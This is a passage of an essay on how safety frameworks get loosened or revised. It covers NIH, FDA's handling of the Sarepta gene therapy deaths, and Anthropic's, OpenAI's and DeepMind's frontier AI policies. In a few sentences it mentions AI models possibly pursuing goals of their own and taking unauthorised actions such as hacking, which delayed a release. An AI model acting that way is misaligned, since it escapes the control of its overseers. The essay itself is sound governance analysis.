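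NIH closed the successor committee in 2025 as part of a federal efficiency drive. The NIH director promised that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues" but did not make clear what they were. The 2016 change does well on the tests of evidence and replacement, the 2019 change is debatable, and the 2025 closure does badly. Each step removed only part of what remained, so there was never an obvious moment to defend the whole arrangement.

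### FDA's flexibility and the Sarepta deaths

In 2025, three patients died of acute liver failure after receiving gene therapies made by Sarepta Therapeutics. Two were teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who could no longer walk and had received Elevidys, a licensed product. The third was a 51-year-old man in a trial of a different therapy for a different muscle disease. Both therapies used the same virus, AAVrh74, to carry the gene.

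Drug Discovery News' *Weekly Rundown* reports that FDA told Sarepta to halt all shipments of Elevidys that July, within hours of the company's report of the third death. The agency also paused trials of Sarepta's therapies for the man's disease and requested a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, on Elevidys. Sarepta had already stopped supplying patients who couldn't walk. It at first refused to stop supplying those who could, but later complied.

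FDA had earlier been flexible about Elevidys. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who then ran its biologics centre, overruled staff reviewers and extended the licence to patients who couldn't walk. Families had pleaded for access, and a boy with Duchenne loses muscle he can't regain while regulators wait for better data. But Elevidys had missed the main goal of its largest trial, and both teenagers who died were in the group Marks had added.

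FDA seemed to be getting stricter in July 2025. In the week of the Sarepta halt, it rejected a melanoma treatment from Replimune, which complained that the agency had not raised its objections in earlier reviews. Yet in January 2026 FDA announced "flexible requirements" for cell and gene therapies, and the new draft guidance followed. The science had not changed much in those six months. Companies and patients wanted faster approvals, and FDA's leaders evidently wanted to provide them.

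One of FDA's responses to the deaths was to withdraw AAVrh74's "platform" designation, a status that helps a company reuse data from one product in developing another. Less than a year later, FDA's June 2026 draft encouraged sponsors to reuse knowledge from similar therapies. The withdrawal makes this later flexibility look more questionable, because a critic could say that FDA had seen the danger of this approach and then recommended it to everyone.

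That criticism goes too far. FDA also learned about a shared virus from the third death, and it used that knowledge to stop Elevidys. In January 2026, it similarly stopped one Regenxbio therapy partly because a child who had received another had a tumour. Reusing knowledge is safe enough if FDA gives bad news from a related product as much weight as good news. FDA also kept its power to order clinical holds.

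### Nine versions of Anthropic's framework

Anthropic has revised its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times since September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes:

| Version | Loosened or dropped | Added | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; several fixed testing methods | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Fixed methods go out of date, and frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
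| 2.1, March 2025 | A promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | The promise added "unnecessary complexity" |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | – | The risks at that level didn't warrant it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause; stronger future security, now only a recommendation to the industry | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | One company can't contain the risk alone |
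| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | – | A power for the company's trustees to request outside review | Mostly clarification |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Access for all regular-clearance staff to unredacted Risk Reports; at least 200 employees still get them | A duty to disclose redactions | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Some of the early changes look like ordinary learning. When Anthropic replaced the first version, it admitted a few breaches, including finishing one set of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then doubled the interval between tests. This meant a similar delay would no longer be a breach, which suited the company, but its explanation that rushing makes tests worse is believable.

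The February 2026 rewrite mattered far more. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised the public that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. The new version contains no such general promise. Anthropic now lists measures that every developer should take to keep the risk low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

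Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, it was allowed whenever a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

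Since February, Anthropic has promised to respond to its rivals as follows. The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Match their overall safety, and delay until it can |
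| A rival has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and a rival is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Supporters of binding rules worry most about the last situation, but a conditional promise can still be useful. Alpha and Beta, the two invented developers, each earn more if both run their safety test than if both skip it. If each promises to test as long as the other does, and each can check, both are better off testing. But Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about its rivals' safeguards, and companies keep many of the details secret. Conditional promises would therefore work much better if an auditor or regulator could confirm what each company had done.

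### The arguments over the pause

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that a careful company that stops while others continue may leave the least careful ones leading frontier development. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. According to the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, such policies were originally meant to make developers work urgently on safeguards by making further progress depend on those safeguards.

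Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came to accept it. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company would not honour. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. Anthropic removed none of its existing safeguards.

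Their objections are serious, though. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer means publicly breaking its word. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses most of what to redact. Williams and Freund add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

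The timing of some revisions invites suspicion. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new version of its policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

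The new threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because of AI itself. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

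However, an honest company would also revise a threshold as its models approached it, because that is when flaws in the definition become obvious. Anthropic's next steps support this more generous reading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the new threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic had just concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model fell short of the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the model assessment covered a single model, while the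 filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic then delayed a release, though it had made no general promise to do so. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company held back its latest model on November 30 because the model could be misused or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied by January. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety, but the company alone will decide when the model is safe enough.

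### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their frameworks depend on what rivals did before Anthropic rewrote its own. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both were making roughly the argument Anthropic made a year later, that one developer's restraint achieves little if others don't share it.

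In 2025, two well-informed companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, moved in opposite directions on a similar risk. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, preferring to handle it through rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. At least one of the companies was probably wrong, and no regulator had to choose between their reasons.

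### Why it matters who makes the change

Companies, doctors and patients can usually object to an important change in FDA guidance before it becomes final, and the change then applies to every company. FDA doesn't earn more if a medicine sells well, although companies' fees help pay for its reviews.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. That is better than California's law, which allows publication up to 30 days afterwards, but the public still cannot comment before the board decides, and the company's revenue may depend on the decision.

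A company's one advantage is that it knows its own models better than any agency does. Agencies also face competitive pressure. In 1977, Tooze told NIH that American scientists were falling behind Europe, much as Anthropic now worries about falling behind other developers. But Tooze had to make his case at a public hearing, where opponents could answer him.

### Ways to stop revision from becoming retreat

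Agencies and companies have already tried most of the obvious safeguards, though seldom together:

| Safeguard | Where people have tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | FDA, NIH and Anthropic; California requires them for material changes to a framework | The organisation that wants the change writes them |
| Comments before the change | NIH's 1977 hearings; FDA's drafts | Slow, and Anthropic's policy doesn't provide for them |
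| Change log | Anthropic | Readers can see a change but can't prevent it |
| Outside review | The Institute of Medicine on RAC; METR on Anthropic's risks | The organisation can ignore the advice |
| Minimum standard | FDA's licensing law; in part, the EU's AI Act and Code | Someone has to set the standard correctly |

Anthropic's change log, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, is better than anything on FDA's page of old points to consider documents. It preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, so readers can compare the results with what the company promised. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic recorded that goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

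Outside reviewers have so far mostly examined Anthropic's models rather than changes to its policy. These reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic can redact confidential information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions affected METR's findings. The Institute of Medicine's study of RAC came at a more useful time, before NIH had decided what to change. An AI developer could similarly ask an outside evaluator to assess a proposal to loosen its policy before adopting it.

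A minimum standard is the only safeguard in the table that can stop a bad revision outright. FDA can change the evidence it recommends for a gene therapy, but it can't drop the requirement that the product be "safe, pure, and potent", because Congress wrote it. Anthropic has set its own minimum by promising to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but its board could revise that promise too.

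In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now asks for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to CyberScoop, he favours stopping companies from training or releasing new models until they have matching safeguards, and suggests that a federal testing centre could decide when a pause is needed. This would restore something like the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to every developer and be overseen by someone other than Anthropic.

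A law could also treat stricter and looser revisions differently. A company that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its framework the same day, but the law could require it to give notice and take comments before loosening it. Regulators would still have to decide how to treat mixed revisions such as Anthropic's in July 2026, which reduced the number of employees entitled to see unredacted reports but also required the company to tell the public when it had redacted them.
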